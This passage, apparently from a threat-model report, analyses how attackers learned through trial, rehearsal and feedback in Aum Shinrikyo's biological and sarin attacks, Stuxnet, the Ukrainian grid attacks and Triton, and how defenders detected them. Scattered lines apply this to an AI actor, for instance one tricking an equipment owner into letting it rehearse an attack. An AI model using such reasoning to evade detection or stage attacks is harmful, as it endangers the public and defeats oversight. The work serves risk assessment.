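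Much of what outsiders know about the failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed leading members of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises its findings on the biological weapons programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He writes that apparently nobody had questioned these members about the programme in detail before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons that had caused casualties. The account therefore relies heavily on memories more than a decade old, and some of the causes of failure are still guesses.

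### Five years of attempts

The group's founder, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. After the group won hardly any votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to help bring one about. Members had already murdered a follower who wanted to leave, the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, and Sakamoto's wife and infant son.

Aum Shinrikyo first attempted mass harm in early 1990, when members released large amounts of what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a very potent poison, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and other sites. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. The group already had reason to expect this, because the material had not affected mice, and a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of poisoning.

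That autumn, police arrested three of the group's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. According to one key member, the group took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

Aum Shinrikyo returned to biological weapons in 1992, this time with anthrax, and released it in a residential area in 1993. Neighbours complained of the smell, and some birds and pets apparently died, but no person seems to have been harmed. Several members accidentally inhaled the material and stayed well. The group altered its preparation and tried again, with the same result. A second attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993, against individuals and a subway station, also failed.

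The group then shifted its focus to the chemical weapons it had been developing in parallel. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. Fox News reports that they were targeting the judges in a commercial dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and people died in a nearby apartment building. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin in five carriages on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour.

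*25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), lists the official figures as 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. Other accounts differ by one death for each attack.

### Why the biological attempts taught so little

After each biological attack, the group could see that nobody had fallen ill but didn't know why. Bleek thinks the group most likely never had a dangerous form of either organism. He also finds weaknesses at later stages and concludes that the programme would probably have failed even if the group had obtained one.

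Trial and error is very uninformative when a plan has several faults at once. Suppose a plan has four faults, each of which is enough to prevent any harm. Correcting one, two or three of them still results in no casualties, so 15 of the 16 possible combinations of corrected and uncorrected faults give the same result. An actor who observes only the final result can't tell whether a change was an improvement and has to guess what to change next.

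Aum also made poor use of the feedback it had. Tests on mice had shown before the first release that the toxin did not work, but the group released it anyway. It also produced anthrax in large quantities without evidence that its material could make anyone ill. More careful people would have stopped and looked for the problem, so the case is weak evidence about what a competent actor could learn by trial. Rosenau (2001) notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel.

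Skill was also part of Aum's difficulty. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, while trained chemists can rely more on established knowledge. Experiments that give laboratory novices AI advice test how far the advice can replace such experience.

The group did make one large correction when it turned from biological weapons, which kept failing, to another approach. Asahara concluded from the failures that the United States had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that American officials did this. But even with a mistaken explanation, switching was a sensible response to repeated failure. An actor can use feedback to choose between approaches without understanding why one of them fails.

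Danzig compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who fire blanks until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded". The comparison describes the group's persistence better than its odds, because no number of further releases would have worked if the biological material was harmless. The group's later attacks worked because it had changed weapons.

The Matsumoto attack, by contrast, gave the group a clear result. The deaths were national news, so the group knew that its sarin could kill, and it saw that no arrests followed. The group learned more from this attack than from its others, but the attack also gave investigators the most evidence. The biological attempts had produced little information for either side.

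### From evidence to a planned raid

Takashi Kakimi, who headed the Criminal Affairs Bureau of Japan's National Police Agency (NPA) at the time, published a book about the investigation in 2025. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of the book by a former tabloid reporter, gives most of the dates below. The accounts of the January newspaper report and the first tracing of the chemicals come from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ).

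| Date | What happened | Days before the subway attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 1994 | Sarin attack in Matsumoto | 266 |
| By late July | Nagano police trace purchases of sarin ingredients to a front company of the group | about 240 |
| Early August | Police learn that a judge in a case involving the group was among the casualties | about 230 |
| End of September | NPA hears of a complaint about fumes that killed plants near the group's compound in Yamanashi | about 170 |
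| 7 October | NPA orders soil samples from the area | 164 |
| 16 November | NPA laboratory finds sarin residue in the samples | 124 |
| 1 January 1995 | The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reports the residue on its front page | 78 |
| February | Members kidnap a man in Tokyo, who dies; police then set the raid for 22 March | between 20 and 47 |

The police who visited after the neighbours' complaints in 1993 took samples of the substance, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, almost two years later. Investigators also lost time after the Matsumoto attack because the local police focused on a resident as their main suspect.

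However, the police had detected sarin at the group's compound by 16 November at the latest. They then failed to stop the group, and the date they eventually chose for the raid was 126 days after the laboratory result.

The review gives several reasons for the delay. Senior officers feared that a raid on a sarin plant would kill their own people, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They also had to consult prosecutors. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction. The NPA wanted the larger and more experienced Tokyo force, but that force could not take part because the group had committed no known crime in Tokyo. The February kidnapping removed that obstacle, and police cited it as the offence on the search warrant.

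These reasons are understandable, and unprotected officers entering a nerve agent plant could well have died. But the police also misjudged the urgency. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), he says he feels responsible for the "indecision" over a crackdown.

The police moved much faster after the attack. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reports that they rounded up members on minor charges such as trespassing, running red lights and failing to return a library book. By early May they had more than 300 members in custody, and they found Asahara on 16 May. They could presumably have brought some of these charges before the attack, though mass arrests for trivial offences would have been much harder to justify to the public then.

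### Whether the expected raid hastened the attack

The subway attack came two days before the planned raid. The reviewer of Kakimi's book writes that the group apparently wanted a diversion, and recalls a police officer saying at the time that the group acted because it had learned of the plan. According to Kakimi, six followers were in the Tokyo police, so a leak is quite possible. Even without a leak, the group knew from the January newspaper story that investigators had found sarin traces outside its compound, and could have guessed that a raid would follow.

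The expected raid plausibly affected the timing. The *Los Angeles Times* adds that the group had reportedly planned a sarin attack from a helicopter for late 1995. If so, the expected raid brought forward a mass killing that the group already intended, and may have made it smaller. The raid cannot explain why the group was willing to use sarin, because it had done so in Matsumoto nine months earlier with no raid pending. The officer's explanation was also convenient for the police, since he used it to argue that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the attack, though the reviewer was not convinced.

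Fear of a raid had the opposite effect in 1990, when the group dismantled its facilities and did not resume its biological work for over a year. One likely reason is that it had no working weapon in 1990, so it lost little by waiting. By 1995 it had a weapon that had already killed people, and a raid would have taken it away. Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that fear of detection deters an actor early in a plan and may hasten an attack near the end.

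The retry model in the first section assumed that defenders who detect a plan also end it. Suppose instead that in one in ten of the cases the model counts as stopped, the actor learned that defenders were about to act and still caused the harm. At a 5% risk of detection per attempt, the average success rate would rise only slightly, from 57% to about 61%. The effect would be much larger for plans detected only in their last stages, and larger still if the defenders took four months to act.

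### How other plots came to light

Aum is a single, unusual case. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used public sources to study a larger sample of 86 terrorist plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009. The study included plots intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The attackers carried out 18, and the authorities foiled 68, or about 80%.

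For each foiled plot, the researchers recorded the first clue:

- In 29 cases (43%), somebody reported the specific plot. Twelve of these were tips from the public, and in another twelve the plotters had tried to recruit an undercover agent or informant.
- In 17 cases (25%), the clue was a link to known terrorists or to earlier terrorist activity.
- In 12 cases (18%), police were investigating another crime. Half of these were crimes that often precede terrorism, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and half were unrelated.
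- In 10 cases (15%), somebody reported suspicious activity.

Suspicious activity and precursor crimes exposed 16 of the 68 plots, or 24%, although two of those 16 came to light through extremist rants, which aren't preparation in any practical sense. If preparatory acts also include the twelve attempts to recruit an agent or informant, the share rises to 41%. Stockpiles of weapons or materials were never the first clue, but they were among the most common finds in later searches.

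Dahl (2011) reaches a compatible conclusion in *The Plots that Failed*, arguing that the authorities disrupt most plots by getting precise information about a particular group's plan, usually through ordinary domestic police and security work. He attributes few of the successes to analysts piecing together faint clues. A plot with fewer human participants has fewer people who might report it, but an AI loses some of that advantage if it needs people to carry out its experiments.

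People can also overlook or mishandle a clear clue. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues that might have helped stop 7 of the 18 attacks. In four cases, the authorities did not fully pursue or share the information. In the other three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. The Japanese police had similar chances, including a tip from an Aum follower about the disappearance of Sakamoto and his family.

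### Whether more preparation goes with more failure

Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, tested the connection directly on US cases since 1980. They counted the known preparatory acts before each incident, such as buying materials, recruiting or observing a target. The failure rate was 31.5% for incidents with up to two such acts, 42.3% for those with three to five, and 72.1% for those with six or more. Failures include plots that the authorities stopped and plots that went wrong by themselves.

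Planning time had a less consistent effect on failure. Plots planned within 20 days failed 24% of the time and those planned over three weeks to three months failed 51% of the time, but the rate was only slightly higher, at 53%, for plots that took longer than nine months. Larger groups failed less often than people acting alone (35% against 49%), contrary to what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that several people can divide the preparation among themselves, so the police notice less of it.

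These figures fit the claim that each additional act adds exposure, but other explanations fit them too. Complicated attacks require more preparation, and they can also fail in more ways even without police involvement. The type of group also matters. Environmental extremists mostly made simple attacks with little preparation, and 78% of their incidents succeeded. Far-left groups prepared the most, with six or more known acts in two-thirds of their incidents, yet they succeeded 76% of the time, so preparation alone does not explain the outcomes.

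### Plots missing from the data

Smith and colleagues could count only the preparatory acts that investigators found. When police detect a plot early, they may watch it for months and record every purchase and meeting for use in court. After a simple attack that succeeds, they may never learn what the attacker did beforehand. Undercover operations also create some of the acts, since a suspect's meetings with an agent are counted. Part of the relationship between preparation and detection may therefore exist because detection produces a longer list of known preparations.

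Their database also contains only cases that led to federal prosecution, so it leaves out plots that were abandoned unnoticed and attacks whose perpetrators were never identified. A Belfer Center policy brief adds that intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and that several widely used databases omit foiled attacks altogether. Omitting successful attacks by unidentified perpetrators makes plots look less likely to succeed, while omitting abandoned and secretly foiled plots makes success look more likely.

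The choice of cases can greatly change the share of plots counted as foiled. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 small attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. They had good reasons, including that such attacks were poorly recorded and a low priority for investigators. Including 135 of them would have lowered the share from about 80% to 31%.

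A researcher at the end of 1994 would not have known about Aum's biological attacks. Nobody had fallen ill from them, the police had not tested their samples, and the members involved had not talked. A list of the group's known attempts at mass killing would have included, at most, the successful attack in Matsumoto and none of the failures.

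## Stuxnet: rehearsed on a copy, then left to run alone

Stuxnet was a computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers seem to have been far more careful than Aum Shinrikyo, which released a toxin that had already failed to harm its mice. According to press reports, they tested the program on copies of the plant's machines until it worked, and only then sent it to Iran. This kind of rehearsal is a third approach, between predicting how an untried attack will behave and learning by trying it on the target.

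Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The product can fuel a power station or, after further enrichment, a bomb. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the machinery, and Stuxnet reprogrammed some of them so that centrifuges would break.

Security researchers have analyzed copies of Stuxnet, and other specialists can check their findings. The account of who made it and how they tested it comes mostly from anonymous officials. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article, draws on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials. The officials described a joint American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games, which began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama.

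### Tests on borrowed centrifuges

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and handed over centrifuges of the same old design as Iran's. The United States stored them in Tennessee. According to Sanger's sources, the officials running the operation borrowed some of them to build a small replica of Natanz, divided among several national laboratories. The computer program broke the centrifuges "after several false starts", and towards the end of Bush's term the rubble of one lay on a conference table in the White House.

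An earlier New York Times report, *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), placed the testing at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. According to The Hindu's reprint, *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), Israel ran centrifuges there that were virtually identical to Iran's. These claims also come from unnamed experts. The United States and Israel may well both have run tests.

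The code gives some independent reason to believe the attack was rehearsed. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, the main analysis by the security company Symantec, says the attackers would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment to test their work. It guesses that five to ten core programmers worked for six months, and labels the whole scenario speculation. Langner (2013), a consultant on industrial control systems, argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the program was too complicated to have had any hope of working untested. He also argues that the tests must have used a group of working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would have reacted quite differently.

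One detail in the officials' story doesn't fit the code well. The tests Sanger describes damaged centrifuges the way the later version of Stuxnet did, but an earlier version, which used a different method, was already in circulation by November 2007. Either its makers tested the earlier method too and nobody told the reporters, or the officials merged several years of work into one sequence.

Tests like these could show whether the program ran on that type of controller and whether it would break that type of centrifuge. They also let the attackers fail as often as they needed to without alerting anyone in Iran. The risk of detection by the target was therefore close to zero for this part of the plan, and in the first section's model, retrying works best when that risk is lowest.

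The tests could not show whether the real plant still matched the copy. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the earlier version of the program useless. A small replica also could not show how other safety systems at Natanz would respond, what the staff would do about the breakages, or where else the program would spread.

### Out of its operators' reach

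The computers that controlled Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers could not count on sending Stuxnet instructions after it arrived. Symantec concludes that they therefore had to build everything needed for the sabotage into it beforehand. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found the same in the earlier version. That version could fetch an updated copy of itself, and infected machines could pass the update along, but its makers had no fine control over what it did.

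Stuxnet took readings from the equipment around it, but its makers had written all its rules for responding to them in advance. The earlier version checked that it had reached the right kind of plant, then waited for production to settle, which could take about 30 days. It resembled Flint's car that edges left when another vehicle comes too close, and it could not deal with problems its makers had not foreseen.

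The wider campaign, however, ran in a slow closed loop. Sanger reports that Obama received updates every few weeks and then authorised the next step. The officials said they learned of the plant's troubles from intercepted communications and from images taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored Natanz. The people behind Stuxnet could therefore use the results of one version to correct the next, but not to correct a version that was already running.

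The attackers could not recall Stuxnet either. In Sanger's account, after outsiders found the program in 2010, Obama asked whether to "shut this thing down" and decided to continue. Langner replies that the attackers had no technical way to call off an attack on controllers they had already infected. They could only stop sending new versions, and they lost even that influence in August 2010, when Iran cut the program's connection to their servers.

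### From a narrow spread to a wide one

The operators had registered the earlier version's servers by November 2005, though Sanger's sources said the operation began in 2006. That version spread only through infected project files for the software engineers used to set up the controllers, and its makers programmed it to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The later version, completed in June 2009, could spread across local networks and on USB drives. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

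One explanation for the change is that the earlier version had not fully achieved its makers' aims, as McDonald and colleagues infer. Langner suggests that the attackers may have lost access to the people whose computers had carried the earlier version into the plant, and so needed a program that could reach it by spreading on its own. He also speculates that new people had taken charge who cared less about secrecy and perhaps saw some benefit in showing the world what such a weapon could do. The loss of access is the simplest explanation, since a program that depends on chance contacts to reach an isolated target is more likely to get there if it spreads more widely.

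The later version also spread more widely, so more people could come across it. A small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported it on 17 June 2010, almost a year after the first known infection. Symantec reported 50 days later that the program could alter industrial controllers. The earlier version went unrecognised for years after somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and Symantec published its analysis in early 2013. Langner doubts that anyone would have found the earlier version without the later one, which still contained the old, disused code.

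The officials Sanger cites blamed Stuxnet's escape from Natanz on a programming error, which they said let it spread from the centrifuges' control system to an engineer's laptop and from there to the internet. Langner calls this technically impossible because the part of Stuxnet on an infected controller could not spread. He thinks contractors carried Stuxnet on their laptops to other clients, whose networks connected to still more companies. His explanation is more convincing because it rests on code that others can inspect, and it is also a reason to be cautious about the technical details in the officials' account.

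### How much damage it did

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, gives the best public estimate of the damage. It uses the IAEA's quarterly counts of Iran's centrifuges. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant, and the researchers concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

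Officials close to the IAEA put normal failures among Iran's centrifuges at up to 10% a year, or about 870 at a plant the size of Natanz. Losing 1,000 within a few months is well above that rate, but a bad batch of parts could also have caused it. Albright and colleagues considered this explanation but found it hard to see why faulty machines would have run for so long before failing. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment Stuxnet targeted. Langner adds that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the breakages may have had another cause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that foreign software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

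Sanger's sources also reported the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they dated it to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after Stuxnet became public. The earlier date is better supported because it rests on inspectors' counts. If it is correct, most of the known damage came at least four months before anyone outside Iran identified the program. If Sanger's sources were right, the attackers broke the centrifuges after Stuxnet was discovered, and the discovery did not lead to its being stopped in time.

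Estimates of the resulting delay vary more than the count of broken machines:

- Internal estimates by the Obama administration, as officials described them to Sanger, put the setback at 18 months to two years. Other experts inside and outside the government were sceptical.
- Langner also estimates two years. He believes that the attackers deliberately limited the damage, and that destroying every running centrifuge would not have cost Iran more time, since it had about 5,000 spares in the summer of 2010.
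- ISIS concluded in February 2011, in a report that Iran Times quotes, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not even delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

These estimates partly measure different things, since a plant can produce more uranium than the year before and still produce less than its owners had planned. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that output had risen to about 150 kilograms a month, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it. Nobody has shown how much of that inefficiency was due to Stuxnet and how much to poor design.

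By rehearsing, the attackers produced a program that could break a centrifuge, but they did not learn how far this would set back a country that was used to replacing broken ones.

### The record of infected machines

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and some details of that computer to a record inside itself, so every copy carried a history of the machines it had passed through. Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran* reports that such information would have let the worm's developers check whether they had reached their target. This feedback was useful because they could not watch the worm's progress directly.

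Anyone who obtained a copy of Stuxnet could read the same record. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* calls the information "largely useless" until the company had enough samples to compare. Other antivirus firms then sent Symantec the samples they had collected, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. By February 2011 Symantec had 3,280 different samples, whose records covered about 12,000 infections. All of these infections traced back to ten initial ones at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran.

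The records were detailed enough to reconstruct much of the campaign. The attackers struck in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010, and targeted one organisation in all three. At another, one infected USB drive apparently went into three computers. Symantec found only one starting infection for the version released in March 2010, which accounted for about 8,300 of the 12,000 infections, or 69%. Symantec warns that its samples may not be representative. The 12,000 infections were also only about an eighth of the infected computers it had counted, so the others may have had different origins.

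The attackers' other source of feedback was infected computers with an internet connection, which reported to the attackers' servers. Symantec monitored that traffic from 20 July 2010 and used it to count 100,000 infected computers.

Stuxnet kept a record and sent reports, and this observation made the operation more visible, as the objection from detection predicts. Without them, investigators would have had far less evidence. But the extra evidence did little to protect the centrifuges. Researchers could read the record only after they had found the program, and by the time they had enough copies to trace where the attack had entered Iran, about a year had passed since the losses at Natanz. Even then, they could not tell from the record who had sent it.

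### What a faithful copy requires

The attackers first needed detailed knowledge of the plant. Sanger reports that an earlier piece of software spent months mapping the plant's control systems, and that Israel supplied further intelligence from inside Natanz. The attackers knew details that even the IAEA had never learned, including exactly which controllers and motor equipment Iran had installed. Rehearsal still required operating near the target, since somebody had to gather this information there before the tests could begin.

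They also needed matching equipment. Langner thinks only a state could have tested an attack on a secret enrichment plant. He expects ordinary power stations and chemical plants to be easier targets because they use standard products from a few suppliers, and attackers have since struck Ukraine's power grid and a Saudi petrochemical plant. Software is cheaper to copy than machinery, and developers already test AI agents on simulated industrial control systems. But simulating the controllers cannot show whether a real rotor will break, just as tests on an empty centrifuge could not have shown what would happen to a full one.

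Finally, the owner of the equipment had to agree to its use. The United States had the right centrifuges because Libya had surrendered them, and US officials authorised the laboratories to destroy some. An AI that wanted to rehearse the same attack would have had to persuade or trick an owner of such centrifuges into letting it destroy some.

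## Attacks on Ukraine's power grid and a Saudi petrochemical plant

Stuxnet's makers could not correct it once it was running inside Natanz. Two later attacks on Ukraine's power grid allow a rough comparison between this kind of preprogrammed attack and direct control. In December 2015, people operated the grid's switches remotely and could respond to what they saw. In December 2016, a computer program carried out a sequence the attackers had prepared. Western governments and security companies attribute both attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, so the attackers were probably about equally skilled.

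### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within 30 minutes and switched off parts of their networks. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, says that about 225,000 customers lost power. Staff told the American investigators that "multiple external humans" had operated the switches.

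*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry body E-ISAC and the security training institute SANS, concludes that people caused the outage by using the companies' control systems directly. It says the malware found on the companies' computers, which some early reports blamed for the outage, helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery. The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, but were still running with limited controls when the US government published its account two months later.

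Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation outside Kyiv switched off and part of the capital lost power. The substation belonged to the transmission network, which carries high-voltage electricity to local distributors. Nextgov's *Ukraine Investigates Suspected Cyberattack on Power Grid* (2016) reports a loss of 200 megawatts, and BBC News' *Ukraine power cut 'was cyber-attack'* says the blackout lasted just over an hour.

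The national grid company, Ukrenergo, did not know at first whether it was dealing with faulty hardware or an attack, but within about a month it had preliminary evidence of an attack. In June 2017, the security companies ESET and Dragos published descriptions of the program they held responsible, which ESET named Industroyer and Dragos named Crashoverride. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to produce the physical effect of a grid attack "semi-autonomously".

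| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Control during the attack | Several people working remotely | A program following a prepared sequence |
| Target | Three regional distribution companies | One transmission substation near Kyiv |
| Affected | About 225,000 customers | 200 megawatts, about a fifth of Kyiv's night-time consumption |
| Length of outage | About three to six hours | Just over an hour |
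| Apparent aim | A blackout and a slow recovery | Disputed: a test, or a first step towards physical damage |

The 2016 program could adapt in ways its makers had provided for. According to Cary and Cebul's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), the attackers knew only part of the target's layout and had the program search for the rest. But they had set its start date in advance, and Dragos found no proof that they had used its channel for receiving new instructions.

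There is also some doubt about whether this program caused the blackout. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated its role in the attack as only "possibly true", three on a scale from zero to five, because Ukrenergo had not publicly confirmed finding it. The report did consider the program fully capable of causing what happened that night.

### The damage that did not happen

The 2016 attack at first looked like the less ambitious of the two. E-ISAC and SANS thought it could have been a test of the program and a demonstration of what it could do. In the Reuters report *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack* (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017), Marina Krotofil, a researcher who helped with the investigation, said that the attackers had not intended anything large, although they "couldn't achieve all their goals".

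Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, reached a different conclusion in 2019, which SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* summarises. He thinks the attackers wanted a wider blackout than in 2015, leading to physical damage to the transmission network that could have taken months or longer to repair. But the attack disrupted fewer of the company's control systems than they had intended, and the step that would have exposed the equipment to damage failed because of coding errors that nobody corrected during the attack.

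Slowik inferred the attackers' aim from the program and the order of its steps, because they have not explained it. Dragos calls this aim their "most-likely intention". Slowik also says it is unclear whether correct code would have caused any damage, because power grids have many other safeguards. The coding errors made one stage of the plan fail, but they may not have been the only obstacle to a blackout lasting months.

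A person watching the attack might not have been able to rescue it either, because they would have had to notice that a step had silently failed, find the fault in the code and fix it in the hour before staff restored the power. Testing beforehand would probably have been a better remedy. Running the program against the right equipment should reveal this kind of error, and Stuxnet's makers reportedly ran such tests with their centrifuges. Either the attackers didn't test this step that way, or their test equipment differed from the real equipment in some way that mattered.

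### Whether feedback made the difference

The attackers who could see what they were doing caused a blackout several times longer than the prepared program did. This is consistent with feedback helping, but the two attacks differed in other ways that could explain the result.

In 2015 the attackers disconnected 30 substations at just one of the three companies, whereas the 2016 outage centred on a single substation. Restoring one site is usually quicker than restoring dozens across three regions, whether people or software switched them off.

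If Slowik is right, the 2016 attack also had a much harder aim than the 2015 attack. Attackers can cut power just by operating switches, but to damage the equipment, they need several more steps to work in the right order despite safeguards that engineers installed to prevent such damage. The 2015 attackers might have failed at this too. If the 2016 attack was only a test, however, an hour without power may have been all its makers wanted, and the short outage would not count against fixed plans.

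The defenders had also changed. The December 2015 cyberattack was the first publicly known to cause a power cut, and Ukraine's grid operators had a year to think about it before the second. This does not seem to have helped them find the intruders, who Krotofil believed had been in Ukrenergo's network for six months, but it may have helped staff restore power quickly.

It is also hard to tell how much the 2015 attackers relied on feedback during the blackout itself. E-ISAC and SANS call them "co-adaptive" because they varied their methods to suit each company's defences. Much of that adaptation could have happened beforehand, since the attackers may have had access for six months or more. The report describes this long study of the target as their greatest strength, above their tools and expertise. After that much preparation, an attack that goes well may need few corrections on the day.

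The two attacks therefore suggest that feedback gives an advantage, but measuring it would require many attacks on similar targets with the same aim, some directed by people and some not.

The attackers had a plausible reason to give up direct control. A program can operate more switches at once than a team of people can, and its makers don't have to stay connected to the target while it runs. Automation may have left the attackers unable to correct mistakes, but it let them aim at hundreds of control systems.

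The attackers kept learning from one year to the next. Cary and Cebul report that two parts of the 2016 program relied on information from the 2015 attack. As with Stuxnet, the plan was mostly open loop while it ran, but the campaign it belonged to was closed loop over a longer period. One feedback step a year is slow, though. What the attackers learn at one site also may not apply at the next, as David Emm of the security company Kaspersky Lab told BBC News when other researchers suggested that the Ukrainian attacks were practice for sabotage elsewhere.

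Both attacks are evidence against the claim that watching a target soon exposes the watcher. In each case the intruders apparently had about six months to study the network, and nobody stopped them. But famous attacks are a biased sample, because intrusions that defenders end within the first week rarely become famous.

### The attempt of 2022

Defenders stopped the next known attack with this family of malware. Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers tried (and failed) to disrupt Ukraine's power grid* (2022) reports that the attackers had entered a Ukrainian energy provider's network by February 2022, around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion. They scheduled the destructive stage for the evening of Friday 8 April. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) concludes with high confidence that Sandworm was responsible and used a new version of the 2016 malware.

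The attackers had apparently become more ambitious. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* says they targeted eight high-voltage substations. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider*, a successful attack would have cut power to more than two million people. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, suspected that Russia wanted the blackout to support its coming offensive in eastern Ukraine.

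Ukraine's government computer emergency team stopped the attack with help from specialists at ESET and Microsoft. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* quotes Zhora, in translation, as saying "we were able to identify it, fight it, and destroy it." In this report's terms, the defenders achieved both detection and interdiction before the attack could do its main harm.

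At least 39 days passed between the intrusion and the scheduled attack. The program's makers assembled it on 23 March, 16 days before they intended to use it. A fixed date helps defenders who have already found the intruders, because the attack will not start early unless its operators notice and intervene. An attacker who is watching may act sooner, as Aum Shinrikyo possibly did before the expected police raid.

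Public attacks also give defenders feedback they can use to adapt. By 2022, researchers had been studying the 2016 program for nearly five years, so ESET could recognise its successor. Haji's *Industroyer* records that Ukrenergo reformed its security and set up a response centre after the attack on its substation. The target in 2022 was a different company, so those reforms cannot explain the outcome of that attack.

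The success may have been less complete than officials first said. According to leaked Ukrainian government documents, the attackers temporarily shut down nine substations, but officials maintained that nobody lost power. Both could be true, because a grid can sometimes supply customers by another route when a substation fails. The discrepancy could also come from an early report that turned out to be wrong.

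The defenders stopped this plan, but Sandworm's campaign continued. According to the security company Mandiant, the group caused another power cut in Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes.

### Two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

The failed stage of the 2016 attack caused no disturbance that anyone noticed at the time. In 2017, attackers' failures shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers had targeted the plant's safety controllers, which are computers that stop machinery when conditions become dangerous. Researchers named the malware Triton.

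Triton was potentially more dangerous than the attacks on Ukraine's grid, because people work close to the equipment that these controllers protect. Israel Defense's *Hackers Attempted to Trigger Saudi Plant Explosion*, relaying a New York Times report, says the attackers wanted to cause an explosion. Cary and Cebul conclude, slightly more cautiously, that without an error in their code, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage. The error instead made the safety system shut the plant down, with no lasting damage. Even with correct code, the attackers would have had to make something dangerous happen in the plant, and nobody knows whether they could have.

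The attackers were exposed by a shutdown in August, but they had already caused one in June without being discovered. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, described both in a public talk in 2019. After the June shutdown, the manufacturer of the controllers checked the equipment and its records for a machine fault and concluded that the problem was mechanical. The mistake was natural, because industrial equipment fails fairly often, safety systems sometimes stop plants unnecessarily, and in 2017 no known malware had ever targeted a safety system.

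More of the safety controllers tripped in August, after the manufacturer had supposedly dealt with the fault. The owner then brought in investigators who looked for an intrusion and found the attackers' program.

A repeated shutdown is much more suspicious than a single one. Suppose ordinary faults stop this part of a plant once every five years on average. An ordinary fault is then by far the most likely explanation for a single shutdown. The chance that an unrelated fault causes another within two months is only about 3%. The second shutdown might still have an innocent cause, such as a fault that the first repair missed, but it gives the owner a good reason to question the first diagnosis.

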